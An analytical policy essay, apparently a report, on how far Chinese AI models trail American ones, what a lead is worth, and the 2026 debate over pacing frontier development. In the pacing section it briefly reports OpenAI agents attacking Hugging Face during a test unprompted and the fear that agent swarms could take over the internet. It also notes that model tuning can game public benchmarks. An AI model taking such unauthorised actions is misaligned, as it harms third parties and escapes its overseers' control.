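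Some of the difference probably comes from tuning. Developers know which public tests customers look at, and they can train a model to do well on those tests without improving it as much at other work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected this of K3 because its abilities seemed brittle outside the standard tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI found the same pattern in DeepSeek V4. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was level with American models about two months old. CAISI chose its own tests in advance, including two whose problems are not public. On one of these, which asks a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

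CAISI is part of the department that administers export controls, so its results could suit a political argument in either direction, but independent work supports its main point. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

Small percentage gaps can also mislead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports Stanford HAI's finding that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on LiveBench, another collection of tests, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on Artificial Analysis's index, while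 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on the index, scored 47, which is 28% lower.

These figures describe different models and tests, and a percentage of a test score doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time. If most problems on a test are easy for both models, their scores will differ only slightly even if their abilities differ a lot. In CAISI's tests, for example, V4 solved 97% of one set of school competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them.

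Comparisons over time are also difficult because the scales change. Artificial Analysis revised its index in the autumn of 2026, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Some of the 18-point gap therefore comes from the revision. Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in. In October 2025 it described the open models' gap as about 7 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its May 2026 table, those two models are 2.7 points apart.

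When scores are revised in this way, lags in months tend to change less than gaps in points. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, was 9.4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's scores at the time and 7.0 points behind on its May 2026 scores. On both sets of scores, o3 had passed V3.2's level in April 2025, seven and a half months before V3.2's release.

### Hidden models and the cost of running them

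All these estimates use models that outsiders can test, but leaders and followers may both have stronger unreleased ones. The actual lag is the public lag plus the difference between how long the leader and the follower hold back their models, and outsiders seldom know either delay. If an American laboratory uses a model internally for four months before releasing it and a Chinese laboratory releases its model after one month, the actual lag is three months longer than the public one.

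A high score may also require more computing power than a developer can offer its customers. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot ran K3's tests at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable or Sol used in similar tests. CAISI gives each model the same token budget on its agent tests, which makes the comparison fairer but may lower the score of a model that needs more steps. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, but DeepSeek had trouble supplying V4.

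An open-weight model can seem further behind than it is if it is hosted badly. *How far behind are open models* warns that researchers with private tests often run Chinese models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and that these companies may run the models badly. CAISI avoided this by running V4 on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

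In cyber tests, the evaluators also switched off the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI place around their models. This is the right way to measure a model's full capability, but ordinary customers get the filtered version. K3 did not refuse, so for someone who wants to attack a network, the practical gap between an American model and K3 could be smaller than the gap in scores.

### How often the leader changes

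The American lead belongs to a group of companies that keep overtaking each other. By the scores in Epoch's May 2026 table, the lead changed hands six times between July 2025 and March 2026:

| New leader | Model | Date | How long the lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 4 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 15 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 weeks |
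| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 10 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Still ahead in May |

OpenAI led for 12 weeks, from the release of o3 in April until the release of Grok 4. The median length of that lead and the five completed leads in the table is about seven weeks.

Some of these changes in the lead may not have happened. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than a fifth of a point, while Epoch's confidence intervals for such models are about ten points wide. In Epoch's earlier table, Gemini 3 Pro stays ahead of GPT-5.2 by two points, so OpenAI does not regain the lead in December. It is more accurate to say that two or three companies were usually tied.

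Anthropic never led during this period. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its best model was five and a half months behind the frontier on Epoch's index, about as far behind as many Chinese models are now. By November 2026, Anthropic had the top public model on Artificial Analysis's index. The two indices aren't interchangeable, but a lag of about half a year evidently didn't stop Anthropic from taking the lead.

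The best Chinese developer changes just as often. DeepSeek had the highest Chinese score on Epoch's index in December 2025, followed by Moonshot in January, Alibaba at the end of March, Zhipu a week later and Moonshot again on 20 April. Models can also fall quickly in the world ranking. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 fell from third place on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI released new models.

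Progress at the frontier has also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. It also found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

Each month of lag therefore means a larger gap in points than it used to. At 15 points a year, a model seven months behind trails by almost nine points. At the earlier pace of just under eight points a year, it would have trailed by less than five. Mowshowitz made this point when he wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that "the months are denser now". This also helps explain why people can describe China as catching up year after year. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI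 at the research organisation GovAI, notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind. Both Chinese and leading models have improved quickly, and Chinese models can keep pace without closing the gap.

### Will AI-assisted research make leads longer?

Laboratories increasingly use AI models to build the next ones. A laboratory with a better model may do research faster and so build a still better one. If this effect is strong, a lead of a few months could grow until rivals could not realistically catch up. Qian lists such self-improvement among the ways Americans hope to widen the gap with China.

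But faster progress alone would not lengthen the lag. Suppose two laboratories have the same chips and staff, learn nothing from each other, and get the same help from a model of a given ability, but one is six months behind. It will reach each level of ability six months after the leader and get the same help from there, so it stays six months behind however fast both progress. The gap in points does grow, because the leader gains more points in those six months when progress is faster.

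The lag grows only if the leader also gets more out of the same level of ability. More chips would have this effect, since a model that suggests a hundred experiments is of limited use to a laboratory that can run ten. Spillovers work in the opposite direction. A simple formula for the yearly change in the gap includes all three effects:

`change in gap = c + (a − k) × gap`

Here c is the number of points a year that the leader gains from having more chips and money. The compounding effect, a, is the extra speed, in points a year, that each additional point of ability provides. The spillover effect, k, is the share of the gap that the follower closes each year by learning from the leader. If k is larger than a, the gap settles at:

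`c / (k − a)`

With invented values of 4 for c, 0.1 for a and 0.6 for k, the gap settles at 8 points, which is the average gap Epoch found between open and closed models in early 2026. If AI-assisted research raised a to 0.4, the gap would settle at 20 points, and if a reached 0.6, it would grow without limit. The spillover effect might also weaken, because if a laboratory keeps its best research model to itself, rivals have no outputs to copy and little to imitate.

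Nobody has measured a or k directly. The laboratories' own figures show heavy use of AI but say much less about research speed. Anthropic's 45-fold rise in daily code per engineer, for instance, covers only part of the work. Suppose writing code once took 40% of the time in a research project and now goes 45 times faster. If nothing else changes, the project takes 61% as long as before:

`0.6 + 0.4 / 45 ≈ 0.61`

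Research would then be about 1.6 times as fast, even if all the extra code were useful. Waiting for experiments to run on scarce accelerators would take up most of the remaining time in many projects.

That favours companies with more chips, but AI assistance could also help small laboratories that are short of people. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Followers can use AI research assistants too. Clark saw early signs of AI research and development with Kimi K3, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude for research on model design. As long as the leaders sell their models, followers can get some of the same speed-up.

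So far, the measured lags don't show leads compounding strongly. Frontier progress began accelerating in 2024, before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code, and reasoning models are a likelier cause. On cyber tasks, UK AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months by July 2026, and Epoch's October estimate of 6–7 months came from different tests. Epoch's average lag for open models in general ability rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, but the timing of a few releases could easily explain that.

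## What a lead in frontier AI would be worth

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly four to eight months. Six months is long enough to win many customers, but few weapons programmes produce anything in that time. The value of the lead depends on what a government or company hopes to gain from it. The most ambitious claim is that the first to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) could dominate everyone else.

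### Decisive advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough for its holder to take control of the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991.

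For this to happen, AI would first have to speed up research enormously. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the old pace, a country seven months ahead would have technology that used to take almost six years longer to develop:

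`7 months × 10 = 70 months ≈ 5.8 years`

That is a real advantage, but the gap between opposing armies' equipment is often larger. If the coalition's technology was 20 years ahead of Iraq's, a country would need a two-year lead in AI to open the same gap. A shorter lead would be enough if research sped up even more, or if the leader then pulled further ahead of its rivals, which the measurements so far don't show.

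The leader would also have to keep its discoveries secret. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, points out in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that Anthropic had only recently claimed to be protected against sophisticated non-state attackers. Foreign intelligence services have more money and patience than those attackers. A rival that stole the model's weights would still need chips to run many copies of it, so the leader would keep part of its advantage.

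Next, the leader would have to turn its research into military power. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways this could happen. Superintelligence might design a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms an enemy's defences, or it might greatly speed up science and economic growth. Growth would take time to produce an army because factories take time to build, so a lead of months would matter mainly if it produced a wonder weapon.

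*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes between two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most conflicts, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent that retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly fits Bostrom's idea, because a government that can still destroy American cities doesn't have to accept American rule. The paper suggests that AI might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop a counterattack.

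The political scientist James Fearon doubts this. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that rivals could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The attacker also has to succeed almost every time. Suppose a country has 300 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is:

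`0.99^300 ≈ 0.05`

On average, three launchers would survive. If a missile defence then stopped 90% of the remaining missiles, the attacker would still face a 26% chance of at least one getting through. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole attack. However, the outcomes might not be independent, because a cyberattack on the chain of command could disable many launchers at once. That makes a cyberattack a more plausible threat to a nuclear deterrent than hunting launchers one by one.

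Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond what people can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply is a good reason not to rule out an unknown weapon, but not a reason to expect one within the few months that a lead lasts.

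Finally, rivals could interfere before the leader benefited from its lead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines one premise of this argument, that Beijing would expect China to lose its standing as a great power, or the Communist Party to lose its rule, if the United States alone had superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that states would act, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres is extremely dangerous. But if Beijing did come to expect such a loss, it would have a strong reason to act before the United States developed superintelligence.

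If each of these four steps has an even chance and they are independent, the whole sequence has about a 6% chance. But the steps are connected, and the later ones would become more likely if AI progress sped up very quickly. A decisive advantage is therefore hard to dismiss, but the present lead of several months would be enough to secure one only if AI progress became much faster than anyone has yet measured.

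### Military and intelligence gains

Armies already use AI in ways that require no superintelligence. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which used Anthropic's Claude and software from Palantir, helped planners choose more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. In an earlier test, 20 people using Maven worked as fast as a cell of 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Israeli military went from about 50 targets a year in Gaza to around 100 a day with a system called The Gospel. These figures measure speed and don't show whether the targets were correct. Späth doubts that people can properly review so many.

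It is also unclear how much of this depended on having the newest model. The Pentagon also needed satellites, data links, bombs and trained staff, and a model six months older might have done much of the same work. Ukraine has no frontier laboratory, yet more than 200 companies there help produce AI-guided drones. Some of these drones use software small enough to run on board to stay locked on a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Späth argues that AI is "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, while other countries can get what they need without building frontier models. His military examples support the claim about other countries better than the claim about the United States and China.

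Cyber operations are the best-documented case in which a stronger model gives a military advantage. Researchers can test a model's cyber skills directly, and an attacker doesn't need to manufacture anything. In the British and American institutes' tests on Chrome, the best American models did far better than Kimi K3.

How long such an advantage lasts depends partly on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose American models can find a type of software flaw six months before Chinese ones can. If software companies and their customers need four months to fix it everywhere, they finish with two months to spare. If the lead is only three months, they are exposed for a month. An intelligence agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign systems, but then American systems stay vulnerable too.

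A country's rivals may also use its best models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. A government that wants to keep an advantage in cyber operations therefore has to limit who can use the model, and the developer loses customers as a result.

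*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national-security leaders, adds that AI could affect how well governments understand a changing situation and adapt to it. Better analysis could be very valuable in a crisis, but outsiders have little way to measure that value.

### Commercial returns

A frontier model loses its commercial value quickly. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about nineteenfold per year. Prices for the newest models have fallen much less, because customers are paying for what cheaper models can't yet do.

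How much a developer can earn depends on how long its lead lasts. Suppose a company spends $3 billion developing a model. After running costs, it earns $500 million a month until a rival offers something as good for much less, and almost nothing after that. The company needs a six-month lead to recover its money, so with Chinese developers four to eight months behind, it might roughly break even. But recently a different American laboratory has taken the overall lead about every seven weeks, and the company would earn only about $800 million in that time.

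Real developers do better than this because customers don't all switch at once, and several companies that are roughly tied can all charge high prices. But many customers don't need the best model. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, told Brookings that some American companies are uncomfortable with Chinese open models but use them anyway, because the models cost 5% as much and the work is not very complex. Closed models still earn most of the revenue, so many customers are paying for quality, but fewer will if older models become good enough for most office work.

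Falling prices hurt the developer but help everyone who uses AI, including people in countries that train no frontier models, so a country can gain a lot from AI without leading in it.

### Jeffrey Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that national power has historically depended more on using new technologies widely than on inventing them. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* challenges what he calls the leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by being first in a few new industries and profiting while others catch up. A review published by the IMF (2024) associates that theory with historians such as Paul Kennedy.

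Ding thinks this misses how general-purpose technologies work. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* gives his three criteria: a general-purpose technology has uses in many industries, can keep improving, and works together with other inventions. Electricity meets all three. The benefits spread across the whole economy, but slowly, because factories have to change their layout and workers have to learn new skills. The country that gains most is the one with many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs. Ding calls the schools, training and professional bodies that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure".

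He told ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, that he had started studying past industrial revolutions to find lessons for competition in AI. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews of the book, summarise his cases:

| Period | What the leading-sector theory emphasises | What Ding emphasises | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
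| First Industrial Revolution | Britain's lead in textiles and steam engines | Britain's many mechanical and civil engineers, who spread machinery across industries | Britain |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Germany's lead in chemicals | America's wide use of machine tools and standardised manufacturing | United States |
| Late 20th century | Japan's lead in consumer electronics | America's faster spread of computers through its economy | United States |

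Japan matters to the argument because it led several of the new industries but still didn't overtake the United States. Ding also compared a larger group of countries to see whether those that trained more software engineers adopted computers more widely.

A simple calculation shows how adoption can outweigh a better model:

`time saved in the economy = share of work that uses AI × time saved on that work`

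Suppose country A's model saves 30% of the time on each task done with AI, but A uses AI for only 20% of its work. A then saves 6% of its total working time. Country B's older model saves 25% on each task, but B uses it for 40% of its work and saves 10% overall. To catch up by improving its model alone, A would need one that saves 50% of the time on each task.

Critics have found several weaknesses in Ding's theory. Drezner finds the history persuasive but says Ding offers no way to tell in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. He also thinks Ding neglects politics. If a change in power starts decades before anyone sees it, few politicians have a reason to prepare for it. In the same collection, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that countries adopt technology through global supply chains that others may control, which matters for AI because adoption requires chips.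 David Kang argues that China is likely to catch up with the United States, whereas Japan never was. One difference is population. China has about four times as many people as America, while Japan had about half as many, so each Japanese person would have had to produce twice as much as each American for Japan to match the American economy.

AI may also spread differently from electricity. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is unique because it replaces workers faster and could drive its own spread. A factory that installed electric motors needed engineers to redesign the production line. If an AI system could itself redesign how a company works, the shortage of skilled people would matter less and the best model could spread within months. A frontier developer could also keep such a model for its own use and compete with companies that would otherwise be its customers.

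So far, Ding's account fits better. Businesses still have to connect AI to their records, check its work and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a model seven months newer doesn't remove those tasks. His theory would become much less useful if AI started to do these tasks with little help. In his 2024 book, Ding concluded that the United States was better placed than China to adopt AI widely because it had more of the necessary skills and its companies used more software.

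### What Washington, Beijing and the laboratories want

American policy has followed more than one idea of what it means to win in AI. Transformer reports that people in the Biden administration came to believe that the first country to reach AGI could gain lasting dominance, and that they tried to slow China by withholding chips. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*, but David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, described victory as the world running on American technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

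Officials who expected AGI to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to sell advanced chips to their main rival. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger among Washington's national-security experts when the Trump administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The administration later allowed sales of the much more powerful H200. Yet in 2024 a congressional commission had recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI, and in September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

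Beijing's published plans mostly concern adoption. Transformer notes that the "AI+" policy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only promises to "explore development paths" towards it. China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also hasn't pooled the country's scarce chips in one project, which it probably would do if it wanted to reach AGI first. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan describes developers that compete in other areas, including efficiency, adoption and robots, partly because of this policy and partly because they lack resources.

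China's spending on robots matches its plans. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. Some prominent Chinese scientists also think that AI must learn to act in the physical world before it can become general, so they see work on robots as a way to reach AGI as well as an industrial policy.

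Chinese laboratories' goals are more ambitious than the government's plans. DeepSeek and Zhipu say they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. The laboratories have much less money to pursue these goals than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But their budgets are limited by what they can afford, and Zhipu might well spend as much as OpenAI if it could.

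The evidence about Beijing is similarly limited, because the Chinese government could hide a large AGI programme or start one later. It has begun to restrict researchers' travel and has proposed export limits on some models, which suggests that it increasingly treats frontier AI as a strategic asset. Still, the clearest race to AGI is among American companies, an argument quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

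### Who benefits from calling it a race

Companies and officials have used competition with China to support almost every position on AI policy. Transformer's article draws on a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues from April 2026 and gives these examples:

| Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Faster data-centre construction and fewer copyright limits on training data |
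| Anthropic | China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first | Tighter export controls |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser export controls |
| Campaign funded by the investor Andreessen Horowitz | A Californian safety bill would let China take the lead | No mandatory safety tests |
| National Security Commission on AI | China's plans and progress should concern all Americans | Five times the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking machines |

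In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all citing foreign competition to argue for their preferred policies in submissions to the White House, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that such appeals help American companies win support from their own government and possibly from others.

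Critics of the race have interests too. Transformer's main funder also paid for some of the research organisations that shaped Biden's export controls, as the article discloses. A claim can still be true even if the company making it profits from it. Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about whether to sell chips to China, but both could be right that it is a serious competitor.

The United States and China plainly compete in AI. Their companies want many of the same customers, Chinese laboratories are only months behind, and both armies want better software. There is much less support for the claim that the two countries are in a winner-take-all race. That claim requires both governments to be trying to reach AGI first, which Beijing's actions don't show and Washington's only partly do. It also requires a short lead to bring lasting dominance, which depends on a speed-up that nobody has yet observed.

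The claim could still become true if enough people act on it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if it believes the United States is already racing. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for China's main AI conference when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant told her that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

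## Why rivals take risks, and when a lead lets them slow down

Safety testing takes time that a developer could spend improving its next model. If OpenAI tests a model for three extra months, Anthropic and Google get three months to overtake it. A company that believes it is in a race therefore has a reason to cut precautions, whether or not winning would bring lasting dominance. A large enough lead should weaken that reason, and much of the 2026 debate about slowing AI down concerned how large the lead would have to be.

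### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this problem into a simple mathematical model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of this score wins:

`score = c − s`

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

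Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level just below s − Δ. Its options are then worth about:

`overtake the leader: s − Δ`

`let the leader win: s × (1 − e)`

Overtaking is worth more whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The highest safety level that doesn't tempt the follower to overtake is therefore:

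`s = min(1, Δ / e)`

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. It can take complete precautions only if its lead is at least as large as e.

This is the leader's best case, because it assumes that the leader chooses first. If both teams choose at the same time, a follower that expects to lose can drop its precautions without making itself worse off, and the leader must then drop some of its own to stay ahead.

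The model measures the lead, Δ, on the same scale as safety. If complete precautions would delay a laboratory by ten months, a Δ of 0.3 is a lead of three months. If they would delay it by five years, the same three-month lead would be a Δ of only 0.05.

### Why more rivals and more information can be dangerous

For larger groups, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. A higher maximum makes skill matter more than risk-taking. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with a maximum of 2.

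| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together. In this example, the average gap between them falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, so the leader has less room for precautions.

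Information about teams' capabilities can lead them to take more risks. If a team knows it is just behind, it can see that a small cut in safety would let it win, and the leader has to respond. Without any information about capabilities, the team couldn't tell whether such a cut would change the result.

Adding teams doesn't always make the race more dangerous. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams take risks. The best team in a large group is seldom weak, so it seldom takes risks.

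Frontier laboratories are probably closest to the bottom row of the table. Outsiders test new models within days, so everyone knows roughly who is ahead, although companies can still hide unreleased models.

Later models complicate these conclusions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) questions whether the closest races are always the most dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager) finds that information does not always add to the danger.

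When luck plays some part in who wins, even a wide gap may not be safe. Suppose a team far behind has a 5% chance of winning with a safety level of 0.8, and a 15% chance if it halves its safety to 0.4. With e = 1, cutting safety raises the value of its position from 0.04 to 0.06. A leader with a 95% chance of winning would gain almost nothing from the same gamble. Accurate measurements of a rival's progress can also help, because a leader that overestimates its rival takes needless risks and could slow down if it knew the rival's true position.

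### What leaks do to a race

Armstrong and colleagues leave out spillovers, although methods and weights constantly pass between real AI developers. The following extension of their formula is original reasoning, not a published result. Let λ be the share of the lead that leaks away before the race ends. Leaks may also make losing less frightening, because a winner whose technology soon spreads can't dominate for long. Let m be the share of e that disappears for this reason. The leader's safety is then:

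`s = min(1, (1 − λ) × Δ / ((1 − m) × e))`

In the earlier case, the lead was 0.3, e was 0.5 and the leader's safety was 0.6. If half the lead leaks and the follower minds losing as much as before, safety falls to 0.3. If the leaks also reduce e by 60%, safety rises to 0.75. Leaks make the race safer whenever they reduce e by a larger proportion (m) than they reduce the lead (λ).

Which effect is larger probably depends on timing. A spy who copies an unfinished training method mostly shrinks the lead, while weights that a company publishes months after launch mostly shrink the prize. Distillation does some of both, but being first for a few weeks is still profitable, so commercial rivals still have a reason to hurry.

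Leaks also affect how much of its lead a developer loses by slowing down. If a follower learns from the leader's models, it slows down when the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers so closely.

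Suppose half of the follower's progress depends on the leader's. If a leader is seven months ahead and safety work delays it by six months, the follower is delayed by three months, so the leader is still four months ahead. How much China gains from following is uncertain, since nobody has measured the effect of distillation directly. But each month of American restraint probably shortens the lead by less than the full month that is commonly assumed.

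ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make American laboratories wait longer before releasing finished models. It expects this to preserve the gap, because Chinese laboratories would also have to wait longer to learn from those models. However, the American companies would keep building stronger models internally, so the rule would give testers more time without slowing the frontier.

### The 2026 argument about pacing

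In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

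He proposed that laboratories give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He did not propose to stop training. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

Qian quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as the American lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. This is close to the formula for two teams, with Δ as the American lead. But the lead is about half a year, and Amodei wants a year or two.

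Anthropic argued in May that democracies must stay ahead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment for Washington* reports that the company's favourable scenario for 2028 has a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would roughly cover the time Amodei asks for. But Anthropic presents the lead as the result of tighter controls on chips and distillation, and does not promise to use it for safety work.

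Qian doubts that Washington would consider any lead large enough. During a visit there, Qian heard from several people that stricter controls would make them more comfortable with pacing, but nobody could say how far ahead the United States needed to be. When tests show China behind, people point to its other strengths.

Qian finds that several of these strengths are weak evidence that China will soon take the lead. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. Chinese companies have no obvious advantage in data either, because about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and laboratories in both countries train largely on the same Western internet. Chinese laboratories also pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

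In terms of the model, officials keep subtracting their other worries about China from Δ, so no measured lead can justify slowing down. A government could avoid this by saying in advance what lead it needs, which tests will measure that lead, and how much of it may go to safety work. Without such a commitment, a government that wants to "get ahead first" can postpone restraint indefinitely.

Other writers think the lead should be measured in computing power rather than months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points to an American advantage of about nine to one in AI computing power. As AI systems do more of the research, more chips mean more artificial researchers and more experiments, so the United States could slow down now and speed up again later if it had to. This is a good argument as long as the advantage lasts, but it weakens if China pools its chips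 in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, or if the United States sells China enough chips to narrow the gap. Parrack considers versions of both objections.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any plausible lead would last. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under his plan, if China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing.

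In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei set out principles for American legislation. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons included the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it, because the answer would show how much of Amodei's objection to a pause is about China. If Amodei would still refuse, a bigger American lead would not change his mind about a pause, though it might allow more pacing.

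### The security dilemma

A lead may also change how the follower behaves. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened, the other responds, and both end up less secure. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, written before Amodei called for pacing, criticised him for ignoring this problem. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

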